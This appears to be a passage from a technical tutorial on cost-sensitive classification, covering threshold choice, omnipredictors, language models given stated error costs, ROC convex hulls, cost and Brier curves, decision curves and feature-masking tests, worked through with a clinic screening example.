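A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Maximum likelihood fits a model by choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. If a model fitted this way can express the true probabilities, moving the threshold is asymptotically optimal, meaning that with enough data no other approach does better. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) shows that if the model is misspecified, moving the threshold is suboptimal and the best parameters themselves depend on the cost ratio.

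*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric example. Each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, both between 0.1 and 1, and the probability of the positive class is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂). The best rule is to act when this probability exceeds a threshold t, which depends on the error costs. For any t, the boundary between acting and not acting is a straight line, so a linear classifier can make optimal decisions for any one pair of costs. But the slope of the line changes with t. At equal costs, the best rule is to act when x₁ exceeds x₂, while at t = 0.2 it is to act when 4x₁ exceeds x₂. A classifier that uses the score x₁ − x₂ is optimal at equal costs, but changing its threshold shifts the line without changing the slope, so it cannot produce the second rule.

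A case with features (0.1, 0.5) has a risk of 0.17 and a case with features (0.6, 1.0) has a risk of 0.375, but both have a score of −0.4. At a risk threshold of 0.2, only the second case should count as positive, but no threshold on the score can separate the two. Gopalan and colleagues note that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can fix this.

The remedy is to train the classifier for the new costs, for instance by reweighting the training cases. Dmochowski and colleagues proved that the reweighted training loss is a tight upper bound on the total cost of errors in the training data. The loss is also convex, which makes it much easier to minimize than the total cost.

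Even without explicit weights, the choice of training loss affects which thresholds count most. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives several standard losses from assumptions about which error costs are likely. Counting mistakes puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, puts more weight on those near 0 and 1. A misspecified model tends to be more accurate around the thresholds that its training loss weights heavily.

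When a clinic moves the threshold on a misspecified model, its loss depends on how far the model is from the truth. The loss should be smaller for flexible models. The boosting study by Nikolaou and colleagues gives some support for this, since retraining for each cost ratio did not clearly beat shifting the threshold on calibrated scores. If the model is simple, such as a checklist, a clinic that still has its original data should train a version for the new costs and compare it with the old model at the shifted threshold.

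Builders can also prepare a classifier for several cost settings in advance. In *Context-Adaptive Deep Neural Networks via Bridge-Mode Connectivity*, Drenkow, Tan and colleagues (2022) trained a continuous path of neural-network weights along which different classes took priority. Users can pick the point on the path that suits their current priorities without retraining. Accuracy on the favoured classes rose, but the builders had to choose those priorities before training.

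### Too few scores to choose from

Some classifiers return only a label, without a score. Suppose the clinic has bought one that labels patients "sick" if both tests are positive and "healthy" otherwise. The 840 patients labelled "healthy" include 56 who are sick, a risk of 0.067. The clinic can follow the labels or treat everyone, and treating everyone is better only if a miss costs more than 14 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 1.8 to 9 times as much, the best policy is to also treat the B-only group, but the clinic can't identify that group from the labels.

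If the original training data are available, an algorithm called MetaCost can adapt the classifier. It estimates class probabilities for the training cases, relabels each case with the decision that has the lowest expected cost, and retrains the classifier on the new labels. But *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that the classifier must be retrained every time the costs change.

A classifier may also return numbers that are barely more informative than labels. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) compared four trained classifiers and four language models on 47,837 IT support tickets. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini gave the same confidence for every ticket, so its AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.500, the same as guessing. Isotonic recalibration reduced calibration error in these tests but did not reliably improve the ranking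 of correct answers above wrong ones.

### One predictor for many costs

Retraining a model for each new cost ratio defeats the purpose of reuse. Gopalan and colleagues asked whether a single predictor could avoid retraining even when the true probabilities are too complicated to learn. They call such a predictor an omnipredictor.

The definition starts with a family of losses, such as all the error-cost ratios the clinic might face, and a reference class of models, such as all linear functions of the features. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, there is a simple way of turning its scores into decisions such that

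expected loss using f ≤ expected loss of the best model in the class + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error. Converting scores to decisions requires no further data. It is essentially what one would do if the scores were true probabilities, which for error costs means applying the threshold formula. The best model in the class may be different for each loss, and f has to compete with all of them.

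Ordinary calibration is too weak to guarantee this, as the clinic's checklist shows. The 260 patients with one point have an average risk of 0.20, so a score of 0.20 is calibrated for them. But 36 per cent of those positive on B are sick, compared with 10 per cent of those positive on A. Multicalibration rules out such patterns among cases with the same score. In the form that Gopalan and colleagues use, the covariance between c(x) and the outcome within each same-score group must be close to zero for each function c in the reference class, at least on average over the groups. In the checklist's one-point group, the covariance between a positive B and disease is about 0.06. Splitting the group by the result of B removes this covariance and gives the ideal scores of 0.36 and 0.10.

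Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated for a class is an omnipredictor for that class and all convex losses that meet mild smoothness conditions. The guarantee also covers sparse linear combinations of functions in the class.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) gives a short version of the argument. It replaces every real diagnosis with a simulated one, drawn so that a patient with a score of 0.36 is sick with probability 0.36. The scores are the true probabilities for the simulated diagnoses, so no rival rule does better on them than applying the right threshold to the scores. Calibration ensures that this threshold rule has the same error cost on the real diagnoses as on the simulated ones. A related condition, multiaccuracy, ensures the same for every rival in the reference class. The threshold rule therefore does at least as well as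 those rivals on the real diagnoses too.

An omnipredictor is harder to train than an ordinary classifier. The algorithm repeatedly searches the class for a function that still correlates with the outcome among cases with similar scores, and refines the scores until it finds none. Each search needs a weak agnostic learner, a procedure that finds a rule somewhat better than chance whenever the class contains a fairly good one. This can be computationally hard for rich classes. The search also needs enough labelled cases in each group to distinguish a real correlation from chance, so finer scores and a smaller ε require more data. The resulting predictor is usually more complex than the models in the class. In the example with two features, no linear function can be an omnipredictor.

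The guarantee also has limits. Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration for a class of functions is not enough to compete with yes-or-no rules made by thresholding those functions, or to handle non-convex losses. A clinic that wants to match every thresholded linear rule would have to include those rules in the reference class, which makes the search harder.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* studies a more modest problem that is closer to reuse: how to correct an existing predictor's scores so that they do about as well as any correction in some class, whatever the loss. It proves that an efficient algorithm exists if the thresholded versions of those corrections are learnable. It also shows that Pool Adjacent Violators, the algorithm used to fit isotonic regression, is an omnipredictor in this sense. Although isotonic regression minimizes only squared error, its corrected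 scores do about as well as any order-preserving correction for all the losses at once. This is a good theoretical reason to choose isotonic regression when data are plentiful and future costs are unknown. But no order-preserving correction can separate cases within the checklist's one-point group, so a misspecified model still needs retraining.

### Telling a language model what mistakes cost

Language models can classify cases from a written description, and users can state the error costs in the prompt. If the models adjusted their decisions correctly for those costs, nobody would need to calculate a threshold. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some models came close to the correct adjustment, but many barely adjusted or did so in the wrong direction.

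#### Medical classification

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) turned the records of 768 patients into text and asked four models to rate each patient's diabetes risk as high or low. The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, in three wordings. Raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should make "high" more likely, and the opposite change should make it less likely. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. Both were larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers paraphrased it. With one paraphrase, Qwen-2.5-32B became less likely to answer "high" as the cost of a miss rose.

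The models had the necessary information in their internal activations. Liu and colleagues could recover from these activations which error the prompt penalized more heavily. They could also recover the patients' risk with an AUC of about 0.83, which is about as well as conventional classifiers predict it.

Newer and larger models do better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models in 18 configurations on 1,248 variants of emergency cases. They asked separately for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation, then inferred the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations. The prompts stated seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal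 reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the stated ratios.

Responding correctly to new error costs can make a large difference. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, with reasoning on, that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the share of clear emergencies it referred to hospital rose by roughly half, and unnecessary referrals did not increase.

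Results are less consistent when the model may also defer the decision. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. Stating the costs usually moved the models' decisions in the right direction, but sometimes not far enough or too far, and in a minority of cases the decisions moved the wrong way. Asking the models which costs they were applying helped little. The costs they reported accounted for 24 to 60 per cent of their decisions, depending on the model and the question, whereas costs inferred from the decisions themselves accounted for 61 to 82 per cent.

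#### From probability to decision

A wrong response could come from a changed probability or from a failure to apply the costs to it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in six small models, whose names indicate sizes of 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used 200 cases from 20 datasets, five pairs of error costs and eight ways of describing each decision. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning costs also shifted the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence about the case had not changed.

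Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8 per cent in three of the larger models. Fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) reduced them to below 2 per cent in the same three models for familiar kinds of description. It worked less well when the costs were described in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or an insurance contract, so anyone who fine-tunes a model this way should test it on the wording its users will use.

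#### Answering or abstaining

Question-answering experiments test a related skill by letting a model answer or abstain and stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. Moon shows that models can also abstain more because they are offered the option, while hardly responding to the threshold. In 12 versions of small open models, telling them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

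A safer approach is to ask the model for a probability and apply the threshold outside the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At penalties of 10 or more, it improved every model's average score by 0.31 to 0.69 on a penalty-adjusted scale. But every score was still below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The models were too confident, so even the correct threshold let through too many wrong answers.

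Most of the models in the emergency study were also poorly calibrated. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend that a hospital have its clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, then choose the threshold that gives the lowest cost on that sample. A threshold chosen this way can compensate for systematic errors in the probabilities, as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between its scores and outcomes stays stable.

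## Choosing between models before the error costs are known

A clinic may have to choose a model before anyone has settled the cost of a missed case there. It can still work out which models could be the right choice, and for which costs.

### True positives, false positives and the ROC curve

Two rates describe how well a yes-or-no rule works, whatever its mistakes cost. The true positive rate is the share of sick patients that the rule flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Flagging nobody gives the point (0, 0), flagging everyone gives (1, 1), and a perfect rule would be at the top left, (0, 1). A model that gives scores produces a point for each threshold, and these points form its ROC curve. The area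 under that curve is called the AUC.

Suppose the clinic also screens for a second disease, which affects 200 of its 1,000 patients, and has two models to choose from, each with a fixed threshold. Model P has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Model Q has rates of 0.90 and 0.30. P therefore misses 80 sick patients and raises 40 false alarms, while Q misses 20 and raises 240. Their total costs are

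P: 80 × cFN + 40 × cFP

Q: 20 × cFN + 240 × cFP.

Q has the lower total error cost when 60 × cFN exceeds 200 × cFP, that is, when a miss costs more than 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. P is correct for 88 per cent of patients and Q for 74 per cent, so a clinic that chose by accuracy would pick P even if a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm.

### Equal-cost lines and the convex hull

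The same comparison can be made on the ROC graph. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two points have the same expected cost if the line joining them has the slope

[(1 − π) × cFP] / [π × cFN],

where π is the prevalence. At 20 per cent prevalence the slope is 4 when the two errors cost the same and 1 when a miss costs four times as much. The line from P to Q has a slope of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 4/1.2, or 3.3. If prevalence falls to 5 per cent and the two models keep their rates, as they would under a pure prior shift, Q is cheaper only when a miss costs more than 15.8 times as much as a false alarm.

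For given costs and prevalence, the equal-cost lines are parallel, and lines closer to the top left represent lower costs. The best model is therefore the one whose point such a line touches first when it slides in from the top left. That point is always a corner of the convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a model below the hull's upper edge can never have the lowest cost.

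Such a model can look like a sensible compromise. Suppose model R has a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.15, so it catches more sick patients than P and raises fewer false alarms than Q. It misses 60 sick patients and raises 120 false alarms. R costs less than P only if a miss costs more than 4 times as much as a false alarm, but Q costs less than R once the ratio exceeds 3. The clinic can discard R without knowing the costs, because at any ratio at least one of P and Q costs less.

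| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| below 0.33 | treat nobody |
| 0.33 to 3.3 | model P |
| 3.3 to 28 | model Q |
| above 28 | treat everyone |

The hull also shows why the checklist for the first disease failed when a miss cost 4. The checklist's two useful thresholds give the points (0.02, 0.72) and (0.28, 0.98). Treating everyone who is positive on test B gives (0.10, 0.90), which is well above the line between those points.

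Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every model on the hull and choosing among them once the costs are known. They call this combination a hybrid classifier and prove that its expected cost is no higher than that of the best available model under any error costs and class frequencies. The hybrid can also reach points on the hull between two models by dividing cases between them at random. If the clinic sends a random 60 per cent of its patients to P and the rest to Q, the combined true positive rate is 0.72 and the false positive rate is 0.15, which is better than R. Mixing never lowers the expected cost below that of the better model, but it helps when there is a separate limit, such as a maximum false positive rate of 0.15. The rates are estimated from test data, so a model slightly below the hull may belong on it.

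### Cost curves and Brier curves

An ROC graph does not show costs directly, so Drummond and Holte developed cost curves. In *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte describes a graph with normalized expected cost on the vertical axis and a single number that combines error costs and class frequencies on the horizontal axis. Each classifier appears as a straight line, and the lowest line at any point along the horizontal axis belongs to the best classifier for those conditions. Users can also calculate confidence intervals for the difference between two lines to see where one classifier is significantly better than the other.

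Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, use a version that keeps prevalence fixed. Its horizontal axis is the cost proportion, c = cFP / (cFP + cFN), which is also the ideal threshold for calibrated scores. The two error costs always add up to 2, so at equal costs the loss is simply the error rate. The losses of the clinic's two models are

P: 2 × [0.08 × (1 − c) + 0.04 × c]

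Q: 2 × [0.02 × (1 − c) + 0.24 × c].

From left to right, P's line falls from 0.16 to 0.08 and Q's rises from 0.04 to 0.48. They cross at c = 0.23, where a miss costs 3.3 times as much as a false alarm.

A model that gives scores has one line for each threshold. The lower edge of these lines shows the model's loss under the optimistic assumption that the user always finds the best threshold. A Brier curve plots the loss when the user sets the threshold equal to c, assuming the scores are calibrated. The area under this curve is the Brier score, and the gap between the two curves is the loss due to poor calibration.

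The classifier for the first disease has a Brier score of 0.056 with ideal scores and 0.063 with the overconfident scores from the previous section. Both versions have an AUC of 0.954, so AUC, like accuracy, doesn't reveal the problem. More than half of the extra loss comes from thresholds between 0.15 and 0.36, where the overconfident scores leave the B-only group untreated.

### What accuracy, AUC and the Brier score assume

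*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) showed that if every cost proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely, several familiar metrics all measure expected loss, but under different assumptions about how people choose thresholds.

If the user never moves the threshold, the expected loss equals the error rate. P's line has an average height of 0.12 and Q's has 0.26, which are the shares of patients they misclassify. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for a classifier that will be used with the same threshold under many different error costs, as well as for one whose errors all cost the same.

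If the user sets the threshold equal to the cost proportion, the expected loss is the Brier score. The clinic would do this with a calibrated model whose costs become known at deployment. If the user instead picks thresholds at random between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the mean absolute error, the average distance between score and outcome. For the clinic's ideal scores, the mean absolute error is 0.112, twice the Brier score of 0.056, so knowing the costs halves the expected loss.

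AUC corresponds to a less familiar policy. The user ignores the values of the scores and treats a share of patients equal to cFN / (cFP + cFN), starting with the highest-scoring. When a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, this means treating 80 per cent of patients. The expected loss is then

π × (1 − π) × (1 − 2 × AUC) + 1/3,

so a higher AUC means a lower loss.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared two models on one dataset under three of these policies.

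| How the user sets the threshold | Related metric | Loss of naive Bayes model | Loss of decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | accuracy | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| equal to the cost proportion | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| to treat a share that depends on the costs | AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases better than the tree, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67, but its scores are poor probability estimates. It does worse than the tree when users rely on those probabilities, but has the lowest loss in the table when they use only its ranking. Which model is better therefore depends on how users will set the threshold.

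For a well-calibrated model, however, the policy behind AUC is wasteful. When both kinds of error cost the same, the clinic would treat half its patients for the first disease, although only a fifth have it. Averaged over all costs, the loss per patient with the clinic's ideal classifier would be 0.19 under this policy, compared with 0.056 if the clinic used the scores as probabilities. Even with a perfect ranking, the policy would result in an average loss of 0.17.

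#### Hand's objection to AUC

The statistician David Hand objected to AUC in 2009 on different grounds. He found that if users choose the best threshold for their costs, AUC is an average of losses over a distribution of costs that depends on the model's scores, so two models trained on the same data are judged against different costs. Flores and colleagues use syphilis to illustrate the problem: a doctor can't tell from a patient's risk of having it how much less harm unnecessary penicillin does than the untreated disease. Hand proposed the H measure instead, which also assumes the best threshold but averages over the same distribution of costs for every model.

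Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replied that the dependence on the model comes from the assumption about how thresholds are chosen. If users set the share of patients to treat, as in the formula above, AUC measures expected loss over a uniform distribution of costs that is the same for every model. Their argument is mathematically correct, but it justifies using AUC only for people who choose thresholds in that way.

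AUC makes more sense when the number of cases people can act on is limited and unknown in advance. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for such problems, for example allocating intensive-care beds. Even there, AUC gives equal weight to every possible number of beds, although a hospital usually has enough for only a small share of its patients. For the clinic, which can treat anyone it judges to need treatment, AUC is useful for checking how well a model ranks patients but is a poor basis for the final choice of model.

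### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often compare models by net benefit. With n patients and a threshold t, it is

true positives / n − [t / (1 − t)] × false positives / n.

The factor t / (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. At a threshold of 0.1 it is 1/9, so the clinic would accept nine false alarms to catch one more sick patient. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula back to Peirce. Decision curve analysis, which dates from 2006, plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares each model with treating everyone and treating nobody.

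For the second disease the figures are as follows. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | Model P | Model Q | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.080 | −0.060 | −0.600 |
| 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.153 | 0.111 |
| 0.03 | 0.119 | 0.173 | 0.175 |

At a threshold of 0.2, Q's advantage of 0.01 is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 patients with no extra false alarms. At 0.5, Q does more harm than good. For a model with adjustable scores, the analyst would recount the true and false positives at each threshold.

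A decision curve can settle the choice between models when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 article on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had a higher AUC than the PCPT model (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit combines the effects of ranking and calibration at the thresholds the doctor cares about, so it can show which model to use when neither AUC nor calibration can do so alone. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a curve for the best net benefit the model could achieve after recalibration, which shows whether recalibrating is worthwhile.

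#### Why averages can disagree

At any one threshold, net benefit and the Brier curve always favour the same model. Millard and colleagues show that the two are related by

net benefit = π − loss on the Brier curve / [2 × (1 − t)].

Because the divisor changes with t, net benefit and Brier curve loss can rank models differently when averaged over several thresholds. Suppose half the clinic's patients want a threshold of 0.1 and half want 1/3. P then has a slightly higher average net benefit than Q (0.108 versus 0.107), but Q has a lower average loss on the Brier curve (0.135 versus 0.143).

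Net benefit and the Brier curve rest on different assumptions about why patients' thresholds differ. Net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant across patients and lets only the cost of a false alarm vary, whereas the Brier curve holds the sum of the two costs constant. The Brier curve's assumption is right if the untreated disease does the same harm to everyone, treatment fully prevents that harm, and patients differ only in how much they mind being treated. A patient who minds treatment more then loses more from a false alarm and less, by the same amount, from a miss.

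Real cases may fit neither assumption. Millard and colleagues give the example of preventing heart disease with lifestyle changes, either alone or combined with statins. The combined treatment costs more and works better, so both error costs change, but their sum stays constant only if the statins add no benefit. In prostate screening, older patients have fewer years to gain from a biopsy and a higher risk of complications. That makes the Brier curve's assumption more plausible, although the two changes may not cancel out. A clinic that wants to average over thresholds should therefore write down the actual costs for each group of patients.

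### Averaging over a plausible range

The Brier score includes thresholds that no doctor would use, a common objection to it in medicine. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss only over cost proportions between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. They derive a simple way to calculate it. Move every score below a up to a and every score above b down to b, and do the same with the true outcomes, coded as 0 and 1. The average loss is

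[mean squared error of the clipped scores − mean squared error of the clipped outcomes] / (b − a),

with both errors measured against the original outcomes. If a = 0 and b = 1, this is the ordinary Brier score.

For the first disease, with cost proportions between 0.2 and 0.3, the average loss is 0.070 with the ideal scores and 0.092 with the overconfident ones. The overconfident scores are 31 per cent worse in this range but only 13 per cent worse on the ordinary Brier score, because it also averages over thresholds the clinic will never use.

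#### The breast cancer demonstration

Flores and colleagues tested the method on a breast cancer dataset. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk exceeds a threshold, but guidelines disagree on the threshold. An older standard is 1.66 per cent, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3 per cent, and other authors often cite 2 per cent. The researchers compared two logistic regression models, one of which used breast density, with two versions of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees. They modified one XGBoost version to use an internal threshold of 2 per cent during training.

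| Measure | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66–3% only | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66–3% only | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model had by far the worst Brier score and log loss (cross-entropy) over the full range, but its loss was about a fifth lower than the others' in the range where doctors disagree. This result held when the researchers moved the bounds moderately. None of the four models ranked women well, so the example is better evidence that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison than that any of these models should guide treatment.

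Few researchers evaluate models this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at the two general conferences, and AUC was the most common at the health conference. Fewer than 15 per cent of the papers used measures such as the Brier score or log loss.

#### When prevalence is uncertain

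The other paper by Flores and colleagues, on clinical priorities, keeps the cost ratio fixed and averages net benefit over a range of prevalences, correcting the scores for each one. The weighting is uniform in the log-odds of prevalence because diseases can be many times more common in one population than another. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight goes to prevalences below 1 in 1,000.

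They applied this approach to predictions of death in intensive care. The model had higher accuracy and AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but lower average performance over the same range of prevalences. It ranked African American patients better but gave them badly calibrated scores. The researchers warn that the public sample was too small to support conclusions about the two groups, so the example shows only how to separate the effects of prevalence, ranking and calibration. Averaging over uncertain costs and uncertain prevalence together is possible but makes the formulas much less convenient.

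### Choosing a threshold with rough costs

A rough idea of the costs may be enough to choose a model, as it was for setting the threshold for the first disease. Provost and Fawcett consider a problem with five negative cases for each positive one, where a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope of the equal-cost lines is then between 1/5 and 1/2, and in their example the same model is best across that range. If the slope could be anywhere between 1/2 and 3, any of three models could be best, so it would be worth finding out more about the costs.

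If the best decision changes within the range of plausible costs and the clinic has to act before it learns more, it should use the expected cost of each error. Averaging the thresholds instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose that for the first disease a false alarm costs 1 and a miss is equally likely to cost 2 or 18. The thresholds for those two costs are 0.33 and 0.05, which average 0.19. But the expected cost of a miss is 10, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.09. The 160 patients who are positive only on A have a risk of 0.10, so the averaged threshold would leave them untreated, while the threshold based on expected cost would treat them. Treating them costs 144 in false alarms, and leaving them untreated results in 16 misses with an expected cost of 160, so the chance that a miss costs 18 is enough to justify treatment.

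#### Asking people for a cost ratio

Doctors can rarely assign a cost to a missed diagnosis, but they may be able to say how many patients they would treat unnecessarily to avoid missing one. If they would treat nine, their threshold for treatment is a disease risk of 0.1. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that such judgements are subjective and vary between clinicians and patients. *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening* suggests that some doctors might act on a 10 per cent risk of a blinding disease and others only on 20 per cent. These thresholds correspond to nine and four unnecessary interventions, so the doctors' cost ratios differ by a factor of more than two.

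It is easier to agree on a range for the threshold than on a single value. Flores and colleagues suggest asking how low the threshold would have to be for the harm of intervening to outweigh any realistic benefit, and how high it would have to be for no patient to wait for that much certainty. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a 2026 study of bleeding after tonsil surgery, used thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. These were chosen to be above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8 to 3.5 per cent but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable.

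The team's upper limit follows from the harm of a miss, but their lower limit depends on how common bleeding is, which doesn't determine the harm of intervening. They mention closer observation and drugs that reduce bleeding as interventions. If closer observation is cheap and safe, it could be worthwhile at a risk of 2 per cent, while a drug with serious side effects might need a threshold above 5 per cent. A team that plans to use one model for both interventions should set a separate range of thresholds for each.

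## Measuring what a model loses when features disappear

So far, every patient has had a value for every feature the model uses. When a feature disappears, a classifier can get worse for two reasons. The remaining features contain less information about the outcome, and the classifier may use them badly because it learned to combine them with the missing one. Changing the model can't restore the lost information, but it can often prevent the second loss. Before any feature disappears, the clinic can measure the two losses separately by hiding features it still has.

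### A masking test

Researchers call this masking. A full test has four steps:

1. Set aside patients with complete records and known diagnoses who played no part in training.
2. Hide each feature in turn, then groups of features that would disappear together.
3. Run the model as it would run in use, with the clinic's own software dealing with the gaps, and add up the error costs.
4. Train a second model on the original training data without the hidden features, and test it on the same patients.

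The second model's error cost minus the original model's error cost on complete data estimates the effect of losing the information in the missing features. If the original model has an even higher error cost than the second model when those features are missing, the difference between them measures the original model's failure to adapt.

Suppose a miss costs 4, a false alarm costs 1 and the threshold is 0.2. The clinic's software fills in every missing test result as "negative", the more common result on both tests.

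| Hidden | Cost with the original model | Cost with a model trained without the hidden tests | Lost information | Failure to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| test A | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| test B | 800 | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| both tests | 800 | 800 | 640 | 0 |

With B hidden, patients who are positive on A get a score of 0.10, although half of them are sick. Nobody reaches the threshold, so all 200 sick patients go untreated. A model trained on A alone gives the same patients a score of 0.50, so the clinic treats them, which leaves 40 misses and 160 false alarms. Losing B therefore raises the total error cost by 640, and training a model on A alone would avoid 480 of that.

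Hiding A alone does not raise the cost, because at this threshold the clinic treats exactly the patients who are positive on B, whatever the value of A. But when B is already missing, hiding A as well raises the cost from 320 to 800, even with a model trained for that situation. Hiding one feature at a time misses losses like this. Features should therefore be hidden in groups that match how they really fail, such as when a laboratory closes or staff stop filling in a form.

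AUC can hide avoidable losses. With B hidden, the original model's AUC falls from 0.954 to 0.80. A model trained on A alone also has an AUC of 0.80, since both models rank patients with a positive A above the rest. At equal error costs, the whole loss is unavoidable because either model would make 200 mistakes, but when a miss costs 4, much of the loss is avoidable even though the AUCs still match. The clinic should therefore add up the error costs at every cost ratio it may face.

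Two things can distort the test. Patients with complete records may be sicker than average if doctors order fewer tests for people who look well. The second model's extra cost also depends on its algorithm and training data, so it may overstate the lost information.

### TabFSBench

In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran masking tests on a much larger scale, with 24 models and 12 public datasets, eight for classification and four for predicting a number. They trained each model on complete data, then removed features from the test data one at a time, at random, or in groups starting with either the least or the most relevant. They judged relevance by a feature's correlation with the outcome. They replaced each removed feature with its average in the training data or, for categories, its most common value.

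The table gives some of the results for datasets with two classes. Each loss is a percentage of the model's accuracy on complete data, and the ranks compare all 24 models by accuracy.

| Model | Loss with 20% of features removed | Loss with 80% removed | Rank on complete data | Rank with 20% removed | Rank with 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 16.1 | 32.9 | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| CatBoost | 3.5 | 23.8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
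| XGBoost | 7.6 | 32.8 | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| TabLLM | 2.2 | 6.6 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| TabTransformer | 1.6 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 | 20 |

ModernNCA, a neural network that predicts from similar training cases, was the best model on complete data but almost the worst with 20 per cent of features removed. TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, had the smallest loss at 80 per cent. But on datasets with more than two classes, ModernNCA was still first with 20 per cent removed, and models that did well on complete data tended to do better with features missing.

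A model with a small relative loss can still be a poor choice. TabTransformer lost only 1.6 per cent at the first step, but it had the lowest accuracy of all 24 models both before and after. Relative loss also depends on a model's baseline and its default answer. When every feature is removed, all cases have the same filled-in values, so a model can only give the same answer each time. XGBoost lost 37.5 per cent at that point and TabLLM 8.0 per cent. Neither had any information left to use, so only their different baselines and default answers can explain the gap.

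Some of the losses in the benchmark came from models failing to adapt to the altered data. Models that Cheng and colleagues trained directly on that data consistently did better than models trained on the original data.

Performance fell more when the removed features were more strongly correlated with the outcome. The fall had a correlation of 0.74 with the sum of the removed features' correlations, and removing weakly related features sometimes improved performance. Correlation is therefore a quick way to choose which features to test first, but it can't replace the test. In the clinic, A has a correlation of 0.51 with disease and B 0.73, yet hiding A alone doesn't reduce performance. Adding up correlations also counts the same information twice when two features overlap.

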